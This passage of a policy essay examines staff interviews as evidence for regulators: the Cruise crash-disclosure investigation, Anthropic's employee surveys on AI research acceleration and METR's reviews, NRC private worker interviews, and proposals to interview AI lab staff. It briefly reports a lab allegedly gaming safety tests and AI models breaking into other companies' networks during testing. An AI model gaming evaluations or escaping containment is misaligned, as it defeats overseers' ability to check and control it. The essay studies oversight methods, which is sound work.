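Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It said Cruise should have described the dragging at every meeting, but that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead. Its best argument is that Cruise was unlikely to send the full video to NHTSA while trying to hide it from the DMV. Before the NHTSA meeting, staff had also chosen the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball".

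This argument explains the plan better than it explains Cruise's silence afterwards. Several people knew by noon that the video had failed when Cruise tried to show it to NHTSA, and a phone call would have fixed the problem. The DMV did not get the file until October 13, three days after asking for it. Cruise seems to have been willing to let regulators discover the dragging but not to point it out, which is hard to describe as either disclosure or a cover-up.

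Under the CPUC's rules, a company can mislead the regulator by leaving out an essential fact, whatever it intended. The prosecutors did allege intent, charging that Cruise supplied the false record to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise had maintained in its settlement with NHTSA that it had made a reasonable review in good faith. About six weeks later, it accepted responsibility for the criminal charge. Its formal position was then harsher on the company than the finding of its own investigators, Quinn Emanuel. This doesn't prove Quinn Emanuel wrong, because companies sometimes admit things to avoid a trial.

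The investigation had limits. Cruise and GM paid for it, and Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any of the regulators, so it heard only one side's witnesses on the disputed phone call and DMV video. Cruise's own security staff did the forensic check. San Francisco's transport agency asked the CPUC for an independent investigation, but the CPUC declined and relied on the Quinn Emanuel report, according to SFist.

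Even so, the report condemns Cruise's behaviour, names senior people and quotes their messages. By the time it came out, 11 employees with some part in the briefings had left. Cruise also had a reason to be thorough, because prosecutors later gave it credit for the investigation and for making witnesses available. Dan Luu, an engineer who annotated the report, thinks the behaviour it condemns is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than at most big ones.

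### What interviews with staff would have added

On October 3, regulators could have learned without interviews that the car had dragged someone. If anyone at NHTSA had asked what the car did between hitting the woman and finally parking, Cruise would probably have given an honest answer, because it had one ready. NHTSA also had the video by early afternoon, sooner than it could have arranged an interview.

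Wood, an engineer, was in the room all day, but he was with colleagues from legal and government affairs, and they had an agreed plan for what to say. His presence was not enough; regulators would have had to question him alone, or at least ask him to describe the whole sequence of events himself.

Interviews are more useful for finding out what people at Cruise knew and thought, which a video can't show. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague came out of the DMV meeting relieved and said "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Another remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". The employee who had set up Cruise's system for reporting to NHTSA, and who was on vacation when the crash happened, said the reports should have included the dragging, though some colleagues had claimed that the rules covered only the collision.

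Some of this evidence was weaker than it first looked. One employee texted that he had heard a participant in the DMV meeting tell people they were lucky. He later said he had not heard the remark himself and could not recall who had told him about it. A regulator with only the text message would have taken him for a direct witness.

The contractors at the scene and the remote operators were the best people to interview, but also the most likely to become unavailable. Quinn Emanuel learned about the two operators only after the December layoffs. One refused to talk and the other never replied. The firm also could not interview four other contractors who had been at the scene, because some chose not to talk after Cruise laid them off and others did not respond. Quinn Emanuel did not consider the missing interviews essential, since it had the documents, but a regulator that wanted to hear from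 these people would have had to call them in October.

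## Staff surveys and interviews in assessments of AI companies

Quinn Emanuel questioned Cruise's staff about a past crash. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks its own staff a harder question, whether a new model is good enough at AI research to be dangerous. A model that could do the researchers' work might speed up the development of its successors so much that safety checks couldn't keep up. Anthropic has automated tests of this ability, but its models now score so well on most of them that the results do little to rule out a dangerous level of ability. By early 2026, the opinions of 16 employees had become the company's main evidence on the question.

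### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

In 2025, a small group of technical staff at Anthropic each spent more than two hours trying Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their own research tasks, taking notes and keeping transcripts. Anthropic asked them whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. None of the seven researchers thought so, although one estimated that it had roughly doubled their productivity and said they now mostly managed several AI agents.

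This was a sensible way to ask, because the respondents had just used the model on work they knew well. But there were only seven of them. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, all seven could plausibly have said no when about a third of its researchers would have said yes.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked employees for a forecast. It showed METR the questions, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes them. The most important one was whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

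Five of the 16 respondents initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question, so after the follow-up, 15 of the 16 respondents had put the chance below 50%.

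Following up is reasonable, and it is how Quinn Emanuel caught a piece of hearsay at Cruise, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied danger. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, and nobody checked. Employees may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation with their employer than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and it rated the problem as minor. That rating seems a little generous, since nearly a third of respondents had dissented before the follow-up and none did afterward.

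The survey's wording also favored reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter precautions, and respondents learned from the opening line that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and either a "<1% chance" option or a free choice of percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report what access each respondent had to the model, and for how long.

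METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it said the survey and the rest of Anthropic's published evidence were not enough to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR also thought the survey asked the wrong question. Research could speed up enormously without being fully automated if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, and sixteen honest, well-informed "no" answers would not rule that out.

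### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic also asks staff how much more they get done with AI. In one survey of heavy users, the median answer was about twice as much and the average was more than three times, so a few people must have given very high figures. For Claude Mythos, a later model, the reported figure was four times. By autumn 2026, employees using the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Colleagues can often see one another's votes in a Slack poll, a problem Feynman avoided by having everyone write down an answer at once.

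People are bad at judging how much AI tools speed up their work. In an experiment in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower, although the programmers believed the tools were helping. Those tools are long out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls the data unreliable, mainly because many developers now refuse to take part if they have to do some of the work without AI. So nobody can say with much confidence how far off programmers' judgments are now.

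Answers also depend on the exact question. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said it was unclear how to interpret Anthropic's figure. It asked the company to state precisely its own view and those of key individuals such as co-founder Jared Kaplan. Ideally, it said, an outside party would question employees, managers or leaders instead.

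METR's investigators later concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's staff probably exaggerated, but anyone who ignored them for that reason would have been more wrong about whether something important was happening than anyone who believed them.

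### What METR learned from Anthropic's staff

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far to use interviews with a frontier developer's staff. Between August 12 and October 29, METR interviewed about 15 key employees on an agreed list of topics that was broad but excluded particularly sensitive matters. It also received surveys of productivity by team and met frequently with two researchers it believed knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration.

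METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The clearest public support is a set of test scores that rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR said the interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling but "challenging to interpret".

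An employee can be right about how much AI speeds up their own work and still give a badly misleading idea of how fast the company is moving. If half the time on a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes people 12 times as fast at the other half, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

Staff gave more useful evidence about how AI was helping. They told METR that it sped up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by doing work entirely on its own, which a test score could not have shown. But METR also says its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so an interviewer who visited for only one afternoon would presumably have come away with a less informed understanding.

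In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read was more hesitant. Anthropic's best guess there was slightly under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

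The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

From what is public, this disagreement came from figures Anthropic had recorded itself, not from anything an employee confided. It is hard to be sure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so it would be wrong to describe the executives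 as denying what their researchers were saying.

Anthropic decided how much METR could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the same August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR said of its first such review, in 2025, that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. Such a developer could, for example, choose which employees to make available.

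### Money, enthusiasm and worry

METR conducted its interviews while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes. Employees with equity had an interest in how their answers looked. This could have led them to overstate Claude's effect on their productivity, since saying that it made them 12 times as productive praises the product. It could also have made them less willing to say that Claude could replace a junior researcher, since that answer might trigger precautions that delay the next release. None of these surveys measured either effect.

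Surveying more employees would not remove the bias that comes from owning company shares, because the added respondents own them too, and a shared financial interest can sway people who don't intend to lie.

It is difficult to keep enthusiasts from skewing a staff survey. Anthropic has good reason to survey the employees who use its model most, since they know best what it can do, but they are also likely to be the ones who like it most. Employees who rarely use the model have less reason to exaggerate, but they also know much less about it. METR especially doubted that respondents who hadn't spent much time with a model could judge the most it might achieve.

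Many people at these companies also worry about AI, which could make them quick to see signs of danger. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviewers had invited 182 people, and they found ten of the 25 participants through personal connections and recommendations. Researchers who don't take the subject seriously were probably less likely to take part.

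In the same study, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers. The developers' researchers may have seen evidence that the academics had not. People who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join a frontier developer. A regulator would likewise have trouble telling whether an engineer's worry came from evidence or from prior beliefs, and could only find out by asking what the engineer had seen.

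Some employees will hold back for more ordinary reasons. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists self-censorship among the practical obstacles to an outside review, though it also cites research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about failings they have kept from upper management. To address the difficulties of such reviews, it proposes remedies from ordinary auditing, such as choosing a competent reviewer, dividing up and monitoring the reviewers' duties, and having the company appoint someone to coordinate with them. A coordinator would save time, but if that person books the interviews, the company knows who spoke and when. The paper's cheapest version of a review avoids this problem by leaving out staff interviews and relying on documents such as organisation charts.

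### What employees do not see

Even sincere employees may not know whether their company is following its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews* points out that senior managers, directors and staff with limited access can all be unsure. If an engineer outside the testing team says that the company always completes its safety tests, the engineer is probably repeating what the company has told everyone.

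AI agents now do much of the work that an interviewer would ask about. In August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic says that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, mostly by directing Claude and reviewing its code instead of typing. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer who approves eight times as much code also has less time to understand each piece of it, which matters more to a regulator than the productivity gain.

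Such an engineer may honestly describe what an agent was told to do, or what it reported having done, without knowing what it actually did. Even the engineer's own hours are becoming hard to measure. Becker and colleagues could not reliably measure how long a developer spent on a task while running several agents at once. The engineer can still tell an investigator which agents were running, who was supposed to check them and where the logs are. It would be unwise to wait long before asking, because logs can go missing, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

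### Questions that staff can answer

Employees can settle many questions about what people did. The Sonnet 4.5 testers could say which tasks they gave the model, how long they spent and where it failed, and they had kept transcripts that others could read. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR examples of the model's mistakes along with other internal data, and METR found that this material added meaningful evidence that the risk was low. A regulator can learn more from an account of a particular failure than from a tick in a box marked "<50%", and can check the account.

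Employees cannot know how productive they would have been without AI, because they did not also do the same work without it. They can say how long a similar task took them two years ago, which is a rougher comparison but is based on work they actually did.

Researchers who know the field well disagree about what will happen next. Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models capable of speeding up AI research or keep them for their own use. Half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models to themselves, a fifth expected public release, and the rest said it would depend. Some argued that no company would hand its competitors such an advantage, while others argued that developers need the revenue from releasing the models. Both arguments are reasonable, and researchers cannot tell from working at a frontier developer which one its executives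 will find more persuasive next year.

Interviewers can still use staff forecasts to decide whom to talk to. Five people at Anthropic initially thought it more likely than their colleagues did that Opus 4.6 could soon do a junior researcher's job. The company said all five had misunderstood the question, and they may have, but a regulator who reached them before the company did could have asked what they had seen the model do.

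## Private interviews at nuclear plants

METR could interview only the employees whom Anthropic made available. The owner of an American nuclear plant has much less control over whom its regulator talks to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, keeps inspectors on site who can speak to any worker in private. The NRC probably has the most developed system of any safety regulator for questioning ordinary staff, and some people have proposed copying it for AI.

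### Inspectors at the plant

The NRC stations at least two "resident inspectors" at every operating plant. They watch the operators in the control room and follow up when equipment fails. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit for larger inspections. An NRC staffer said that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant for safety (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*).

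A resident inspector makes it easier for workers to speak up. A mechanic who sees the same inspector every week can mention an odd valve reading without first deciding that it amounts to wrongdoing. The inspector also knows the plant well enough to ask precise questions. Cruise's remote operators had no such inspector to talk to. Inspectors can become too friendly with people they see every day, so the NRC has traditionally reassigned them after at most seven years.

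### The right to a private conversation

Under *Consultation with workers during inspections* (10 CFR 19.15, eCFR), NRC inspectors may "consult privately with workers" about radiation protection and other matters the agency regulates. Workers may also speak privately with an inspector during an inspection about anything they think has contributed to a violation. Company representatives may accompany the inspector for the rest of the visit, but they cannot insist on joining these conversations.

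These interviews are voluntary, and managers may notice who attends. Attendance reveals less if inspectors talk to many people. NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 describes an inspection late that year at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, where inspectors held interviews and focus groups with 179 people. A focus group is a poor place to accuse a supervisor, though, because colleagues hear what everyone says.

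### What happens to a worker's report

The NRC calls an unverified report of a possible safety problem or violation an "allegation." Workers can make one to any NRC employee, including a resident inspector, or submit it by email or through a free hotline. The NRC tells workers in a brochure that it expects them to go to their employer first if possible but doesn't require it.

The NRC then writes to the worker, normally within 30 days, setting out the concerns as it understands them. This takes little effort and gives every worker a chance to correct any misunderstandings. Anthropic gave that chance only to the five employees whose survey answers were alarming.

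The NRC tries to keep a worker's name from the employer, but it tells the worker beforehand that it may have to reveal the name to deal with an urgent safety problem, obey a court order, inform Congress or investigate deliberate wrongdoing. If a worker alleges retaliation, the NRC has to tell the company who complained, because the company cannot explain why it dismissed someone without knowing which worker the complaint is about.

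An employer may also guess from the details of a complaint who made it. The NRC publishes no figures on allegations for most small companies that handle radioactive material, because even a count could help the employer identify the person.

Inspectors check many of the concerns themselves, and a separate office investigates suspected deliberate violations. The NRC also sends some concerns to the company and asks it to respond. This saves inspectors' time, and the company may well be able to check a maintenance record faster than anyone else. Asking the company works much worse for a complaint about senior managers, who would learn what the NRC had heard and could influence the reply.

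When the NRC finishes, it writes to the worker again with the result, but it can't do this for people who never gave a name. In 2024 someone anonymously alleged that workers at the Quad Cities plant were afraid to raise concerns, and the NRC found the complaint too vague to evaluate.

### How many allegations turn out to be true

The NRC received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024. Some were about "materials" companies, which handle radioactive substances outside power reactors, for example in hospitals and fuel factories. One allegation can contain several concerns.

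| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 268 | 261 |
| Reactor concerns that the NRC confirmed | 26% | 18% |
| Materials concerns that the NRC confirmed | 56% | 39% |

Over five years, the NRC confirmed an average of about 22% of reactor concerns and 47% of materials concerns. The difference doesn't show that reactor workers are less truthful. Many of the materials reports in recent years came from members of the public who had seen radioactive products for sale online, and such sales are presumably easier to check than a claim about what a supervisor meant. A concern can also go unconfirmed because it lacks detail, whether or not it is true, as the Quad Cities complaint shows.

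Allegations are useful to the NRC even though only about a fifth are confirmed, because it also treats the number of allegations at a plant as a warning sign. The median operating plant had three allegations from people on site in 2024. The NRC looks more closely at a typical two-reactor plant if it has more than three times the median, and it adjusts the threshold for smaller and larger sites. Two plants crossed the threshold that year, Quad Cities with 11 allegations and Saint Lucie in Florida with 20.

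The warning can be hard to interpret. A surge in workers contacting the NRC may mean that they have stopped trusting their managers or started trusting the NRC. A low number may mean that nothing is wrong or that people are too frightened to contact anyone. After the 179 conversations at Quad Cities, inspectors concluded that workers felt able to speak up.

### The ban on retaliation

NRC regulation 10 CFR 50.7 bars plant owners and their contractors from punishing a worker for raising a safety concern with the NRC or the employer. It also bans employment contracts and settlements that would discourage workers from doing so. The NRC can fine a company for retaliating, but it can't give the worker the job back. For that, the worker has to complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, under section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The department can order the employer to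 reinstate the worker and to pay lost wages and damages.

Retaliation, which the NRC calls discrimination, was the largest category of concern in 2024. To get an investigation, workers have to give facts suggesting that they raised a safety concern, that their employer then took action against them at least partly because of it, and that the people responsible for the action knew about the concern. In 2024, 41% of the retaliation complaints about reactors met this test.

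The NRC report gives the outcomes only as percentages. The smallest whole numbers that fit them are 56 complaints, 23 of which met the test for an investigation. By the end of April 2025, six of those 23 cases had closed, five because the worker withdrew. The NRC had not confirmed any of the year's complaints by then, but most of the 23 cases were still open.

Before investigating, the NRC offers mediation to workers who meet the test. It made 18 offers in 2024, and eight led to an agreement to mediate. Historically, about half of mediated cases have ended in a settlement. Mediation can get compensation for a worker much sooner than an investigation, which can take a year. But when the two sides settle, the NRC drops the matter and never finds out whether the company retaliated.

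### The company's lawyer in the room

A private interview is much less private if the company's lawyer attends. Workers may bring anyone they like to a voluntary interview, including that lawyer, as the NRC accepted in *Sequestration of Witnesses Interviewed Under Subpoena*, the notice for its first rule on the subject. The legal dispute was about interviews under subpoena.

The rule began as a draft by William Parler, the NRC's general counsel, in *Promulgation of Witness/Lawyer Sequestration Rule for OI Investigations* (1988). The commissioners had asked for the draft after a congressman raised the matter. The rule took effect in 1990. It kept witnesses apart and let investigators exclude a lawyer who also represented someone else, such as the employer, if they had a "reasonable basis" to believe the lawyer would hinder the investigation.

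The NRC was concerned that a lawyer effectively picked by the employer may have trouble helping a worker answer candidly without harming the company. Interviewing witnesses separately also achieves little if the same lawyer sits through every interview. And a worker who wants to criticize a manager will probably hesitate to do so in front of a lawyer the company is paying.

A group of reactor operators, whom the rule was partly meant to help, challenged it in court. They had reasons to want the company's lawyer, who knows the plant and costs them nothing. The NRC licenses operators individually and can take a license away, so an operator in an interview may be in as much trouble as the company. Without the company's lawyer, the operator has to find and pay for another one or face a federal investigator alone. Investigators might also be tempted to exclude a lawyer for being effective.

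In *Professional Reactor Operator Soc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1991), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck down the part of the rule about excluding lawyers. Federal law gives anyone an agency compels to appear the right to a lawyer, and the court thought a "reasonable basis" was too weak a ground for interfering with the witness's choice of lawyer. It rejected a free-speech objection to the rule.

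The NRC withdrew that part of the rule in December and proposed a stricter version (NRC 1991). Under the current rule, investigators can exclude a witness's lawyer only if they have "concrete evidence" that the lawyer's presence would obstruct and impede the investigation (10 CFR 19.18, *Sequestration of witnesses and exclusion of counsel in interviews conducted under subpoena*, eCFR). A witness whose lawyer is excluded can appeal to the commissioners or postpone the interview to find another lawyer.

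This test is hard to meet before an interview starts. It is not enough that the employer pays the lawyer. The best evidence would often have to come from the worker, who would have to tell investigators that the lawyer was a problem and risk the company working out who had told them. An investigator would often do better to ask the worker for a voluntary conversation before anyone has sent a subpoena or called a lawyer.

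The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, has a similar rule for subpoenaed witnesses (*Sequestration of witnesses and exclusion of Counsel*, eCFR). In workplace safety inspections, who may attend an interview depends more on the employee's rank. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets inspectors question employees privately. In practice, they keep company representatives out of interviews with ordinary workers but let managers have the company's lawyer present, because what a manager says can count as the company's statement. Mine safety inspectors do much the same.

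Inspectors can apply a rule based on rank without proving that anyone intends to obstruct them. The rule also protects the company's interests in the interviews where they are most at stake. But it works badly for people in the middle ranks. Thiokol's Allan McDonald, for example, would probably have counted as management, so the company's lawyer could have sat in on his interview. The dispute over shared lawyers also comes up in consumer-protection cases.

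### Saint Lucie

People on site at Saint Lucie made four allegations in 2023 and 20 in 2024. The most common concern was a chilling effect, the NRC's term for workers believing that someone is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns.

In June 2024, an inspection team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. The team concluded that they felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, although most were reluctant to use the company's program for employee concerns. A specialist in safety culture led a separate review of the operations department, which runs the reactors. After about 75 interviews, the reviewers found that senior managers' behavior had made people afraid to speak up, and that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their bosses.

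Both findings may well be right, because they concern different departments. Interviewing the right department mattered more than the number of interviews. If the NRC had stopped after the first 12 interviews, it would have cleared the plant even though most of the people at the controls were unwilling to report a safety problem to their managers.

The company's own program would not have revealed everything either. Its representatives had noticed more concerns from operations but no complaints of retaliation, while the NRC had received six such complaints.

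The NRC closed all six complaints without confirming any, and a third of the workers chose not to pursue theirs. None of the six seems to have met the initial test, because NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists the plants with complaints that did, and Saint Lucie is not on it. The NRC therefore confirmed that managers had made people afraid to speak, but not that they had punished anyone for speaking. Workers may have feared punishment that never happened, or they may have been punished in ways that were as hard to prove as McDonald's punishment was.

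Inspectors returned in December 2024 to check the company's response to the problem, and again in March 2025, when they spoke to 29 people, mostly from operations. They found no new problems. Allegations from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026). The fall alone could mean that people had given up complaining, but the interviews make it more likely that things had improved.

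When the NRC finds that workers are afraid to speak up, it typically sends the company a "chilling effect letter" to ask how it will fix the problem. The NRC did not send one to any plant in 2024, and it did not explain in its annual report why Saint Lucie did not get one. In 2016, it sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority over a similar problem among operators at the Watts Bar plant.

The NRC has also done much more than send a letter. Workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had complained for years about safety problems and retaliation. In 1996 the NRC ordered the plant's owner to hire an independent organization to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. All three of Millstone's reactors were shut down at the time, and one never restarted.

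### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the burden of its inspections and speed up its licensing. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), King, the agency's top staff official, proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. King argued that the plants had become safer. For example, the number of events that could have led to serious accidents had fallen by about 60% in 25 years. The commissioners approved most of the plan on March 25, 2026.

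Each current plant will keep at least two resident inspectors. They will take over some work from the regional specialists, including parts of the security and emergency inspections, and fill gaps elsewhere. Workers can still find an inspector to talk to, though the inspector may be busier.

The bigger change for interviews is to the team inspection that checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. It included the 12 interviews at Saint Lucie and the 179 conversations at Quad Cities. Until 2026, a team of about four did this inspection every two years. King wanted to hold it only when there was a sign of trouble, and noted that the team visits had produced none of the 12 most serious findings in this area over ten years. That record is a reasonable argument when the concern is broken equipment, but it is little evidence of whether staff were afraid to speak.

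In a vote published by the NRC, one commissioner objected that giving the work to resident inspectors would lose a fresh perspective. The commissioners kept the team but cut it by two members and sent it every three years instead of every two. According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), they also narrowed its scope to the plant's program for correcting problems.

It is unclear how much the new teams will ask about fear of speaking up. The procedure in force since September, NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), still lists confirming that workers can raise safety concerns as one of its objectives. But Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* lists a review of obstacles to the "free flow of information" as optional. The procedure allows 64 to 81 hours for the whole team visit. If inspectors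 spent all 81 hours on one-to-one interviews with 179 people, each person would get about 27 minutes, and no time would be left to review records.

Regional managers can still order a special inspection if resident inspectors or allegations point to trouble. The NRC therefore depends more on workers coming forward. That would have worked at Saint Lucie, where many people complained, but it would work badly at a plant where workers were too afraid to contact even the NRC.

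King also proposed that inspectors do one of the regular radiation protection inspections remotely, with video meetings if they think they need them. Workers can't take an inspector aside during a remote inspection.

The legal rights have changed less than the inspections. The NRC amended Part 19, which covers private interviews, in March 2026, but the eCFR text still requires concrete evidence to exclude a lawyer. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists two more rules planned for 2026 that would amend Part 19, one on small reactors and one on radiation protection, but does not give details.

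Inspectors may lack the experience to use these rights well. A new inspector can ask the same questions as one with 20 years' experience, but is less likely to notice when an answer makes no sense. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving the agency were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff.

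The NRC is also putting licensing and inspection teams into the same units, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). This should help inspectors learn what a company promised when it applied for its license. But the managers of those units will face an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors, so they might not welcome a worker's complaint that takes months to check.

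The NRC plans to finish reviewing the new inspection program in December 2028. King's case for the cuts relied mainly on accident precursors, emergency shutdowns and inspection findings, so the review would need another measure, such as how many workers the inspectors spoke to in private.

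## Proposals for regular private interviews with AI staff

Nuclear inspectors can interview plant workers privately about problems at the plant. No government appears to have had a regular program of private interviews at AI developers by late 2026, although researchers had been proposing one for at least two years. Officials may have talked to staff informally or in secret. The closest equivalent was a one-off report for the US State Department, which included concerns from unnamed employees of AI companies.

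### What AI staff told Gladstone

The State Department commissioned *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) in November 2022. It hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI, under a contract that TIME put at $250,000. The report describes thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including security experts, cloud company staff, officials in three countries, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier developers. They included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*.

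Gladstone published some of the employees' concerns without naming them or their companies. One employee said their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another said their lab expected to build human-level AI soon but lacked good enough measures to contain it. Technical staff at many labs privately thought their lab's security would not stop a sophisticated thief. Someone with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass questions the lab had seen in advance.

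Many of these people had thought about going public. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that they expected to lose their influence over their company's decisions if they did. Laws against retaliation do little to address this fear, because a company can keep paying a critic but stop inviting them to meetings. An employee who talks privately to an official puts much less of that influence at risk.

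The choice of interviewees is one weakness of the report. In GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Harris said that Gladstone already knew the field's main contributors and had spoken to many of them personally. The firm also sought out executives, people who build new capabilities and skeptics about AI risk. But people who will talk to an acquaintance about catastrophe are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the report's executive summary does not say how many of the 200 worked at a frontier developer. Gladstone also had an interest in the conclusions, because its plan recommends that the government invest heavily in educating officials about AI, which is the company's business. The State Department did not endorse the report's contents.

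A bigger problem is that several of the allegations rest on one person's word about an unnamed lab. No lab could rebut them, and no official could ask the right lab to fix the problem, unless Gladstone told the State Department more than it published. The worry about containment was reasonable, since by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, according to The Intercept. But readers in 2024 could not tell whether the warning came from either company.

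Still, the contract cost about $1,250 per person consulted, including writing the report, which is very cheap. A government that repeated the exercise with its own interviewers could keep the names of the labs and follow up.

### Asking every month

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a US agency regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly. It argues that researchers are often the first to notice a new ability or a warning sign. Under the reporting rules of the time, developers had to give the government the results of their safety tests, but they did not have to report a dangerous ability that staff noticed by chance halfway through training a model.

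One of their fictional scenarios shows what an interview could add. A company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run it. The model can help design biological weapons, but its safeguards pass the company's tests. Some of the scientists think outsiders will find a way around the safeguards, others disagree, and the executives side with the optimists. In a filing, the company would report that the model passed its tests. An interviewer who spoke to a few of the scientists would learn about the disagreement. Lawrence Mulloy left out a similar disagreement when he first described the Challenger teleconference.

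Wasil and colleagues suggest asking about:

- the most impressive things the models can do
- how much AI is speeding up the company's research
- which abilities are most worrying for national security
- the company's safety plans and safety culture

Wasil and other co-authors wrote a separate paper on "semi-structured" interviews, in which the interviewer prepares a list of questions but can pursue whatever comes up. This format suits the purpose well because officials can compare answers to the same question across companies and from month to month, and can still hear about things they had not thought to ask. The question about research speed is the least promising of the four, since Anthropic's own staff have struggled to answer it. An interviewer might learn more by asking what unexpected things a model did last month.

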